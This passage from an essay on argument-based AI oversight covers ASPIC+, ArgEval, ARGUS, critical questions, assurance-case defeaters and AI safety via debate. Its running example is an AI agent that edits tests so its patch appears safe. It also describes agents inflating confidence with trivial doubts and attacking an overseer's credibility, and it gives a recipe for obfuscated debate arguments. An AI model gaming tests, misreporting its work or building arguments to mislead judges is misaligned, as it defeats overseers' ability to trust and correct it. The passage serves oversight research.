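*LLM-ASPIC+* (Fang et al., 2026) keeps the two objections apart by returning to formal rules. A language model does the initial interpretation and reasoning, and an ASPIC+ program then resolves the conflicts, according to *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026). For the patch, the program would treat the evidence from the log as an attack on the premise t, "all the tests pass", and the evidence of editing as an attack on the named rule r₁. Only the attack on the premise would depend on preferences.

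There is good reason to leave this step to a program, because language models make mistakes in it. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 of them on *ArgGYM*, a set of 1,440 problems in ASPIC+. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely, but only 57.5% of those that asked where the support for a claim had failed and which arguments were responsible. It also did worse under the weakest-link principle (71.8%) than under last link (92.9%), although these were different sets of problems. The 18 models did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

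An ASPIC+ program doesn't make these mistakes, but it depends on the language model to translate the text correctly. If the model writes r₁ as a strict rule, the program will ignore evidence that the agent edited the tests. A wrong score in a numerical system usually does less damage, because the objection still has some effect.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

Argumentative LLMs are locally contestable, meaning that an overseer's correction affects only the claim in question. The system writes new arguments for the next claim and may repeat the mistake. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls a method globally contestable if people can inspect its mechanism, the mechanism faithfully explains its decisions, and correcting it on one case can improve its results on others.

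Their system, ArgEval, achieves this by writing its arguments before it sees any case. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. ArgEval worked as follows:

1. A language model read four clinical guidelines and listed the possible treatments. Dejl and colleagues kept nine common ones.
2. For each treatment, the model wrote general arguments for and against it, with a base score and a condition for each. One argument against surgery, for example, applied only to patients aged 65 or over.
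3. For each patient, the model extracted facts such as age and the location of the tumour from a short description.
4. A program removed the arguments whose conditions the patient didn't meet and applied DF-QuAD to the rest.

The conditions restore part of what DF-QuAD loses. When an argument is true in general but irrelevant to a particular patient, ArgEval removes it completely, much as an undercut would. In the patch example, an overseer could add the condition "the agent did not edit the tests" to the argument from passing tests, and that condition would also apply to every later patch.

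#### Results on 360 patients

Dejl and colleagues wrote 360 patient descriptions covering every combination of four ages, three tumour locations, three genetic test results, five levels of general health and two sexes. Sex shouldn't affect the choice of treatment, and they included it as a distraction. They labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, using rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The table shows the share of scores that matched these labels.

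| Model | Asked directly | Best argumentative LLM | Best of eight ArgEval settings | Worst of eight ArgEval settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.628 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.849 | 0.443 |

ArgEval's best setting beat direct prompting for Qwen3-30B, but not for gpt-oss-20b. Dejl and colleagues chose the best settings using the same patients used for this comparison, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. ArgEval needed much less compute because the model processes each patient's description only once and does not reason about each treatment separately.

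The settings interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Giving gpt-oss-20b a template of standard premises and questions raised its match rate from 0.69 to 0.80 when the graph had one layer of arguments, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.70 when the graph had two. The two worst results came when the model chose each treatment's starting score instead of using 0.5. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient.

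The match rate is also a rough measure. A "recommended" label matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" matches 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" matches 0 to 0.5. Taken literally, these ranges let a score of exactly 0.5 match every label, which favours systems that start there and stay close to it. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked the treatments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The setting with a match rate of 0.443 scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for direct prompting. It put the treatments in nearly the right order but gave many of them scores in the wrong range.

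#### One corrected case

To test global contestability, Dejl and colleagues corrected ArgEval's advice for one patient, an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. They used a version of gpt-oss-20b with a match rate of 0.80. This version had scored both surgery and a long course of radiotherapy at 0.51, although neither was suitable.

The arguments about surgery were sound, but the model had not inferred that surgeons can't safely remove a tumour from the thalamus. Dejl and colleagues added this point to the descriptions of the facts the model had to extract. The arguments for surgery then no longer met their conditions and were excluded, leaving two arguments against it, with scores of 0.88 and 0.7. Surgery's score fell to 0.02.

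The radiotherapy correction was less convincing. Four supporting arguments, with scores between 0.87 and 0.93, outweighed two attacking arguments with scores of 0.85 and 0.80. Dejl and colleagues lowered all four supporting scores to 0.75 and raised the attacking scores to 0.97 and 0.90. By the formula, these six changes moved the treatment's score only from 0.515 to 0.4995, just far enough to count as "not recommended". The four supporting arguments still combine to almost 1, so even an attack of strength 1 would have left the score just below 0.5. A doctor who knows of a decisive reason against a treatment therefore can't express it as a single attack on the recommendation, and would have to write it as a condition or aim it at every supporting argument.

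With both corrections, the match rate for all 360 patients rose from 0.80 to 0.88, or about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240. This is a large gain from correcting one patient's case, and it brought the system level with asking gpt-oss-20b directly. However, a third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, and half were 75 or older, so many of the other cases closely resembled the corrected one. Real patients and real patches vary more. The researchers also knew the right labels when they chose the new scores, and they leave tests with other users for future work.

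Global corrections can also spread mistakes. If an overseer wrongly decides that edited tests are harmless, a local correction lets one bad patch through, but a global one affects every later patch with edited tests. Before accepting a global correction, it would therefore make sense to rerun past cases and see which verdicts change.

### Finding the cheapest repair

*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) uses a program to search for the kind of corrections that people worked out by hand in ArgEval. It represents a language model's explanation of its own answer as one of Dung's graphs. When new evidence conflicts with the explanation, the program finds the smallest change to the graph that gives a chosen argument the desired status, such as "accepted". Xiao and Li prove that these repairs satisfy an adapted version of the AGM postulates, which are standard conditions for revising beliefs when new information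 arrives.

How hard the problem is depends on the rule for accepting arguments. Under the grounded semantics, a program can determine in polynomial time whether a repair exists within a given cost. Under the preferred semantics, the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases may take far too long in a large graph. An overseer who needs a quick answer therefore has another reason to use the grounded semantics, which is the cautious rule.

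Xiao and Li tested ARGUS on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. ARGUS scored 10.3% higher on faithfulness and 14.5% higher on contestability than the best earlier method based on argumentation. These are relative gains, so a faithfulness score of 0.60 would rise to about 0.66. ARGUS also needed fewer edits than the other methods that can make repairs.

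The repair with the lowest total penalty is not always the right one. Suppose the overseer adds the objection that the agent edited the tests, and someone asks the program to make "the patch is safe" accepted again. If every edit has the same penalty, deleting the objection may be the repair with the lowest total. Restoring the original tests and running them would be a better response, but it takes work outside the graph. The overseer should therefore set the penalties, make the penalty for removing evidence very high, and choose the target status based on the evidence.

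### Faithful by construction?

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from such graphs as "faithful by construction". This is correct for the calculation, because the verdict depends only on the arguments, scores and formula, and anyone who has them can recompute it. Conventional programs also do this kind of work very reliably. Deveci and colleagues compared two separately written ASPIC+ programs on 11,400 evaluations, and the programs agreed on the grounded status of every claim.

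The calculation also makes it easy to see which arguments mattered. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) organises a discussion between several language models as a graph, then removes arguments one at a time and recomputes the outcome. In the original patch example, removing the argument about the tests would lower the claim's score from 0.6 to 0.2, and removing the one about deleted records would raise it to 0.9. These results are much easier to interpret than those from deleting a step in a chain of thought.

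But an opaque language model supplies the arguments and the scores. Suppose the manager's note about today's release leads the agent to score the passing tests at 0.95 and the deleted records at 0.3. The claim that the patch is safe then reaches 0.83. The graph accurately shows how the system got from the scores to the verdict, but not how the note influenced the scores. There is evidence that models leave real influences out of their chains of thought, which is a reason to expect the same here, although none of these studies of argument graphs planted a cue to see whether it changed the scores.

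The graph still helps the overseer, who may never learn about the note but can see that 0.3 is too low a score for evidence of deleted records, and can change it. An overseer who does know about the note can also have the agent score the arguments several times with it and several times without it. If only the score for the deleted records changes, that is the score the note affected.

ArgEval leaves less room for such influences because it sets the scores before it receives the case. A note about today's release can't affect scores set last month, though it could still affect the facts the model extracts. For example, it could lead the model to report that nobody edited the tests, but an overseer can check that against the files. This resistance to influence is a stronger reason to prefer ArgEval's design than its accuracy, which was about the same as direct prompting's.

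Fixing the scores in advance doesn't help if the model never wrote the relevant argument. If no argument or condition in the graph mentions edited tests, the program will calculate that the patch is safe, which is the correct result for that graph, and the overseer will have to think of the objection themselves.

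## Finding the right objection

An overseer looking for an objection can start from a list of standard questions. Most everyday arguments follow one of a few dozen patterns, such as appealing to an expert or inferring a cause from its effect, and each pattern tends to fail in the same few ways. Argumentation theorists call these patterns argumentation schemes and call the standard questions that test a scheme its critical questions. The best-known collection, *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, describes about sixty schemes.

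Critical questions could help when the agent's record leaves out the exception that applies, because someone else writes them and the agent can't remove any.

### An appeal to expert opinion

Suppose the agent instead argues that its patch is safe because the engineer who maintains the database says so. This is an appeal to expert opinion, a scheme whose two premises are that a source is an expert in a field that includes the claim and that the source asserts the claim. The step from these premises to the conclusion that the claim is true is defeasible. The table lists the scheme's six critical questions, each with an answer that would damage the agent's argument and the attack that this answer makes possible.

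| Critical question | Damaging answer | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | She started last week and has never run a database | Undermining (first premise) |
| Is she an expert in the right field? | She knows databases, but the patch changes the login page | Undermining (first premise) |
| What did she say that implies the claim? | She said only that the code was tidy | Undermining (second premise) |
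| Is she personally reliable? | She approves whatever her manager wants to release | Undercutting |
| Do other experts agree? | Two other engineers say that the patch will delete records | Rebutting |
| Does her opinion rest on evidence? | She never opened the patch | Undercutting |

Only the question about other experts leads to a rebuttal. An overseer can pursue most of the others by finding out about the engineer and what she said, without understanding the patch. As in the Holland Park example, the kind of attack a question leads to depends partly on how the agent writes its argument. If the agent lists "she tested the patch" as a premise, evidence that she never opened it becomes an undermining attack.

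In ASPIC+, an attack needs an argument with premises of its own, so a question alone is not an attack. In 2006 Thomas Gordon and Walton proposed dividing critical questions by who has to supply the evidence. If someone asks whether the engineer's opinion rests on evidence, the person relying on her has to show that it does. But someone who suggests she is dishonest has to give a reason. For AI oversight, it makes sense to put more of this burden on the agent, since it usually has the files and can search them quickly. A hostile critic could then keep asking questions forever, but a fixed list of six limits how many the agent has to answer.

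The agent's original argument, from passing tests to safety, is an argument from sign, a scheme in which one thing normally indicates another. A critical question for this scheme is whether something else would better explain the sign. Edited tests would explain the passing results, so this question could lead an overseer to the right objection even if the overseer had never heard of an agent editing its tests. Similarly, an agent that reports "I looked for bugs and found none" is making an argument from ignorance, and the obvious question is how thoroughly it looked.

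These questions are very general, though. An overseer who asks "Would something else account for this?" still has to think of comparing the test files with last week's versions. Someone also has to choose the right scheme, because the wrong one leads to the wrong questions. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 46 argumentation tasks. On the group of tasks that includes recognising schemes and fallacies, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.29 without worked examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Current models are much stronger and probably do better.

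### Questioning nine models about moral dilemmas

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used critical questions to test how well language models can defend their own arguments. They chose 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer, so they could not score the answers as right or wrong. They scored the defence instead, in four phases:

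1. A model answers a dilemma. The researchers keep the reasoning it wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave to the reader, and put each through the remaining phases separately.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in the text, usually from a list of 13, and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the defence.

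The scoring follows the philosopher Trudy Govier, who asks whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. An argument with an unacceptable premise can be undermined, and one with irrelevant or insufficient premises can be undercut. The scoring has no criterion for rebuttal, because a rebuttal would require independent evidence about the right answer. The judges marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met, first for each answer and then for the defence as a whole. The defence failed if any criterion was marked "not met".

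Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges could have produced 7,200 sets of scores, which the researchers call cells. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, which removed 400, and refusals and technical errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778.

| Model | Cells with a failure | Dilemmas with the same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | reasoning hidden |
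| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because only 18% of cells contained a failure. Two judges who each marked 18% of defences as failed at random would agree about 70% of the time.

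#### Where the defences failed

Almost all the failures concerned sufficiency. The judges found irrelevant premises in fewer than 0.5% of cells for every model, and very rarely found unacceptable ones. Claude's defences as a whole gave insufficient reason in 51% of cells, and Llama's individual answers did so in 47%.

This suggests that an overseer should focus on the inference step and ask whether the reasons would be enough if they were all true. That is probably good advice for moral dilemmas, where the question supplies the facts and a model has little need to invent any. But a report on a patch is full of facts that the overseer didn't supply and may not have seen, so the rarity of bad premises in this study is no reason to assume that the tests ran. Checking the log is quick, so it makes sense to do that first and then spend the remaining time on whether passing tests are enough.

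Treating these failures as faults has a further problem. Henselmans and colleagues found that low-scoring defences were about as long as high-scoring ones but contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" made up 1.34% of the text in defences whose answers gave weak grounds, compared with 0.88% in the rest. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cells, and far more often kept the conclusion and qualified it.

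Sometimes a model should narrow its claim. If an overseer asks whether the tests cover two users saving at once, and they don't, the model should reply that the patch is safe for one user but might not be for two. The scoring penalises this narrower claim because, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion. Training a model to get high scores could therefore teach it to defend its first answer more stubbornly. The scores are safer to use for catching defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises.

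Claude and Llama account for 68% of all failures, but the results for both are in doubt. The judges disagreed on 29% of Claude's cells and 30% of Llama's, far more than for any other model. Llama often ignored the required answer format, so the program wrongly treated its whole response as reasoning. Claude judged its own defences, but GPT-5.4 found them insufficient about as often, so self-judgment probably doesn't explain Claude's result. GPT-5.4 was also a judge and a subject, and it had the lowest failure rate. Without Claude and Llama, the failure rate drops to about 8%.

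#### A different argument for the reader

The models used the same scheme in their reasoning and their justification on only 58–80% of dilemmas. The most common scheme in both was value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it promotes some value. Its share fell from about 72% of the reasoning to 67% of the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since a single model labelled all the texts and could have labelled similar arguments differently. Also, the "reasoning" for Claude and Gemini was only a summary from the provider.

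Still, on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, an overseer who drew up critical questions from the justification would have been testing a different kind of argument from the one in the reasoning. Where both texts are available, the overseer should question both. On most criteria, models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had to paste the reasoning back into the conversation, so the models had more text to draw on when defending it.

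### Making an attack and diagnosing a defeat

Critical questions help an overseer find a possible fault, but working out how that fault affects the rest of a dispute is a different skill. *ArgGYM*, the set of ASPIC+ problems from Deveci and colleagues, measures the two separately. It divides its 1,440 problems equally between twelve tasks. In six, a model analyses a set of premises and rules, for example by labelling claims or predicting what a new fact would change. In the other six, it has to change the set to produce a required result, such as getting an accepted claim rejected. A program then runs the modified set to check whether the change worked.

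One of the analysis tasks, defeat diagnosis, is close to what an overseer does. The model receives a claim that has lost its support and has to identify every point where the support fails, the argument responsible, and whether the attack is undermining, undercutting or rebutting. In some problems it also has to explain why a counterattack failed to save the claim. The table compares this task with the task of constructing an attack, using each model's best overall setting.

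| Model | All tasks | Constructing attacks | Diagnosing defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 99.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 54.2% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 44.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is much better at constructing attacks than at diagnosing defeat. Several of the other models did better at diagnosis than at attack, so we can't conclude that attacking is easier for models in general.

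Gemini diagnosed every problem correctly under the last-link principle, but only 15% under the weakest-link principle, which also counts the earlier steps. Giving it more time to think did not change its overall diagnosis score. DeepSeek showed the reverse pattern, with 28% correct under last link and 73% under weakest link. The models therefore seem to struggle more with applying a particular rule about preferences than with telling an undercut from a rebuttal, which is another reason to let a conventional program work out the defeats.

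The scoring also counts a diagnosis with even one mistake as a failure. With partial credit, Gemini's answers averaged 94%, so a human overseer could probably use most of them. But an almost complete diagnosis may be no help if the one item it misses is the undercut about edited tests.

An attack in *ArgGYM* succeeds if it changes the labels as required, whether or not it is true, so the high score for constructing attacks doesn't show that a model can find true objections. In a similar task, where the model has to get the opposite of a claim accepted, one reference solution adds two strict rules. One infers from an existing premise that the claim is false, and the other infers from the same premise that a rule supporting the claim doesn't apply. A critic that did this to the patch would be making up its evidence. The task measures whether a model knows which part of an argument an objection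 would have to target, and the overseer still needs someone to look for a true objection.

#### Training a small model

Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on newly generated problems. The reward came from the program that checks the answers, whereas in debate a judge's verdict can train the critics. After training, the model solved 53.3% of 1,440 held-out problems, up from 20.4%.

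| Held-out problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six construction tasks | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Constructing attacks | 15.0% | 89.7% |
| Six analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Diagnosing defeat | 15.8% | 24.4% |

This is a big improvement for a model small enough to run cheaply, and it held on problems more complex than any the model was trained on. But nearly all of the improvement came from construction. Diagnosis improved by less than 9 points, even though the model received partial credit for incomplete diagnoses during training. An overseer using this model as a critic would get many attacks that fit the structure of an argument, but would need another way to decide which ones deserved attention.

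The training also did little for reasoning in ordinary language. Scores rose by 1 to 2 points on three existing tests of reasoning with exceptions or new evidence, and did not change on two others. One of those two, Belief-R, tests whether a model revises an earlier conclusion when new evidence warrants it, which the model almost never did before or after training. A critic with this weakness might keep pressing an objection after the agent had answered it. These results come from a single training run, so a different reward might produce a better balance.

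### Which objections models reach for

A critic may also favour one type of attack whether or not it suits the case. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) studied how models respond to attacks on their character. They had five models write replies to personal attacks in 97 exchanges between candidates in American presidential debates. Each model played a generic debater in one condition and the attacked candidate, with background from Wikipedia, in the other.

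The researchers sorted the replies into three groups. Rebuttals give evidence against the accusation, as when Hillary Clinton answered a remark about her stamina by citing her travel record. The researchers include undermining in this group. Replies in the second group undercut the accusation by denying that it supports the conclusion, and those in the third attack the accuser's character in return.

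| Who replied | Rebutting or undermining | Undercutting | Attacking the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

As generic debaters, the models undercut twice as often as the candidates did, and Gajewska and colleagues conclude that models overuse this kind of reply. But the evidence for a general habit is weak. The difference disappeared when the models played a candidate, and the figure varied widely between models, from 5% for Grok 4.1 to 27% for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 4.1 mini. Two of the three raters that sorted the replies, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, were also among the models tested, although they agreed fairly well with the human rater. Politicians also aren't an obvious standard, because an undercut may well be the best answer to a personal attack, which is often irrelevant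 even if it is true.

The most troublesome reply for an overseer is an attack on the overseer's credibility. Suppose the overseer says that the agent edited the tests, and the agent answers that this overseer has misread logs before. That answer is a legitimate undercut if the overseer is relying on memory, like Simon's remark that Herbert is incompetent, but it is irrelevant if the overseer has attached the log. Gajewska and colleagues model political debate with a rule that rejects every argument from a speaker who has lost credibility. That may describe how audiences behave, but in an oversight tool, an attack on a person should affect only the arguments that depend on that person's word.

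### Defeaters in safety engineering

Safety engineers already review arguments this way. Before a car or a nuclear plant goes into use, its makers may have to write an assurance case, a structured set of claims and evidence meant to show the system is safe. Reviewers then look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt part of the case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method called eliminative argumentation around rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters. These correspond closely to the three attacks in ASPIC+.

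The engineers write the defeaters into the case and then try to eliminate each one. For the patch, they might write "unless someone edited the tests" beside the step from passing tests to safety, then compare the test files with the originals to remove the doubt. The overseer can then see which doubts the engineers investigated and how. An ordinary report that mentions no problems looks the same whether the agent checked for edited tests or never thought to.

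Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters (reasons for doubt) eliminated out of the number identified. This works reasonably well when the people listing the doubts want to find the serious ones. An AI agent that writes its own list could add 50 trivial doubts, eliminate them all and report 50 out of 51, leaving only the doubt about the edited tests. The overseer should therefore read the remaining doubts and ignore the ratio, and someone other than the agent should add to the list.

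Finding defeaters takes expertise and imagination, and engineers have to repeat the search whenever the system or the regulations change. Several groups have tried using language models to help. *CoDefeater*, by Gohar and Lutz (2024), had models look for defeaters in the assurance cases of two systems. The models found defeaters that analysts already knew about and plausible ones they had not foreseen. These results were early, but the unforeseen defeaters are the more valuable finding, because an overseer gains most from an objection that nobody had thought of. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) applied a language model to cases written in eliminative argumentation notation, where each defeater has to attach to a particular claim, piece of evidence or inference.

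Defeaters are easy to generate, but people then have to decide which ones are worth investigating. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines this step using 171 AI-generated defeaters from two industrial cases. One case, with 317 nodes, covers a car's adaptive cruise control. The other, with 506 nodes, covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. The researchers reviewed the defeaters by hand, measured how much the reviewers agreed, and then tried to automate the review.

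They break each defeater into three parts: what the flaw is, where in the case it applies, and why it is a problem. An overseer could require the same from any AI critic. For the patch, the flaw is that the agent edited two test files. It applies to the rule that infers safety from passing tests, and it is a problem because the edited tests may pass no matter what the patch does. An objection such as "the testing may be inadequate" would fail this requirement because it doesn't name a flaw that anyone could check. Stating where the flaw applies also makes the type of attack clear.

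## Debate rules that narrow a dispute to one claim

Even when a critic states an objection precisely, someone still has to decide whether it is right. If the critic says the agent edited two test files, the agent may reply that it only corrected a spelling mistake, and the critic may dispute that too. An overseer who can't follow the code soon has even more to read. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, under rules meant to narrow the dispute to one claim that the judge can check.

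### One path through a tree of arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In each zero-sum debate, two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most useful true information. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

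In one example, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Beaches and weather also matter, but the debaters have to stick to one line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bob had already given a better destination than Alaska.

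The possible statements and replies in a debate form a tree. The full case for an answer is the whole tree, which is too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path to a single leaf. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each will have steered towards the other's weakest point. Similarly, an amateur can count the score at the end of a Go game between two professionals and make a reasonable guess about who is better, without understanding the moves.

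Counting prime numbers shows how the dispute narrows. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, and also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 40 splits, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

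The theorem in the 2018 paper replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies a solution for it to check, it can answer those in NP. With two debaters, a polynomial number of turns and optimal play, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For a question q and statements x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the answer is "yes" exactly when

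∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge rules for her whatever Bob says.

Optimal play is a very strong assumption because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. With real debaters, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. The debate must also end in something the judge can see. Debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, as is debating whether the tests ran if the judge has no log that the agent couldn't have changed.

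### Rules learned from human debaters

OpenAI researchers tried debate with people in 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One expert defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem, another defended a wrong one, and a judge without their expertise had to choose. One problem was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates weren't reliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and kept returning to the most persuasive part of their case.

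The researchers then added rules to stop the tricks that had worked. The table lists the main rules from Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020), each with the closest attack in ASPIC+.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that the researchers added | Closest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steered away from weak points | Each side states separate claims, the other objects, and the debate continues on one disputed claim | Undermining |
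| Made true claims that were misleading together | A debater can dispute whether the claims support the answer | Undercutting |
| Exploited doubt about whether a vague claim counted as true | The debaters defend rival answers, and the judge picks the better one | Rebutting |
| Changed the meaning of a term | A debater can question a saved copy of the other | None |
| Sent the debate round in circles | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next branch | None |

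Barnes and Christiano don't mention ASPIC+ or its three attacks, so the last column is an interpretation of their rules. The match is also loose, because a disputed premise becomes the conclusion to be defended in the next round. An objection that starts as undermining can therefore turn into a rebuttal, as Jan's testimony did in the Holland Park example.

In the 2019 version, each debater made two to four claims per round. These claims and the one they supported could total at most 250 characters. Each debater then objected to the other's claims or to the structure of the other's argument. The debater facing an objection could concede it or challenge it, and one challenged objection became the topic of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate, so one mistake by the judge at the end could decide the outcome. The formal systems instead compute a verdict from all the arguments.

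#### Cross-examination

A short debate about primes shows why the rules needed cross-examination. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10, and then to whether there are two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are prime, but adding these two to the primes up to 5 counts 5 twice, so the honest debater should attack the inference. If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false, and the honest debater should attack it as a premise. The dishonest debater therefore gains by leaving the word vague until the other has committed to an objection.

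Under the cross-examination rule, the honest debater can put the question to a copy of the opponent saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument came under attack later. In the example it answers that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10, which makes the claim false. If copies give conflicting answers, the honest debater can show the conflict to the judge. (People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who leaves the room and answers later from the debater's notes.)

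For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theorem from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, whose problems have solutions that a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination could make training unstable, because each debater has to stay consistent with its own copies while being unpredictable to an opponent that is another copy of the same model. They thought this game might have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own.

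With the patch, a debater could use the same trick by taking "safe" to mean "will not crash the program" when defending the premises and "will not delete records" when drawing the conclusion. Defining "safe" at the start of the record prevents this switch, but cross-examination can also catch ambiguities that nobody anticipated.

Letting debaters dispute whether the claims support the answer also fills a gap in ASPIC+, which allows no attack on a step labelled "strict", even if the label is wrong. An agent would probably label the addition of two counts strict because it looks like pure arithmetic, but under the debate rule a debater can still object that the ranges overlap. This makes the debate rule safer when the agent writes its own labels.

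#### Paying to continue

To deal with a debater who keeps sending the dispute back to the same question, the rules attach a small score penalty to continuing. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will accept the penalty. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater chooses the next branch, and if both will, one is picked at random to choose it. A debater who knows where the flaw is has a good reason to accept the penalty, while one who is only stalling loses a few points each time.

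### When nobody can find the faulty step

Elizabeth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Her perpetual motion argument was a good rebuttal, but the rules required an objection to a particular part of the dishonest side's argument, and she couldn't find the mistake in it.

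Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, and the argument is too long to search. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater says that it is not prime, runs a standard test that confirms this, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

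1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. It is therefore prime.

(To make the choice a real puzzle, both claims should cover only factors up to the square root of RSA-2048. It has exactly one prime factor in that range.)

One of the first two claims must be false. A debater who could reliably tell which one could factor the number, and the example assumes that neither debater can do that. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater splits the disputed range again, and the honest debater has to guess again.

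Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would fool a judge, who might see that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build such arguments for all the questions they were studying. The recipe is:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
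3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if everyone took it for granted.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, and defend both points in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows how quickly the mistake gets lost. Let F be the false answer, and let A, B and C be statements that each have a 50% chance of being true. The debater defends F with A and A ⇒ F. The next round replaces these two claims with four:

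- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

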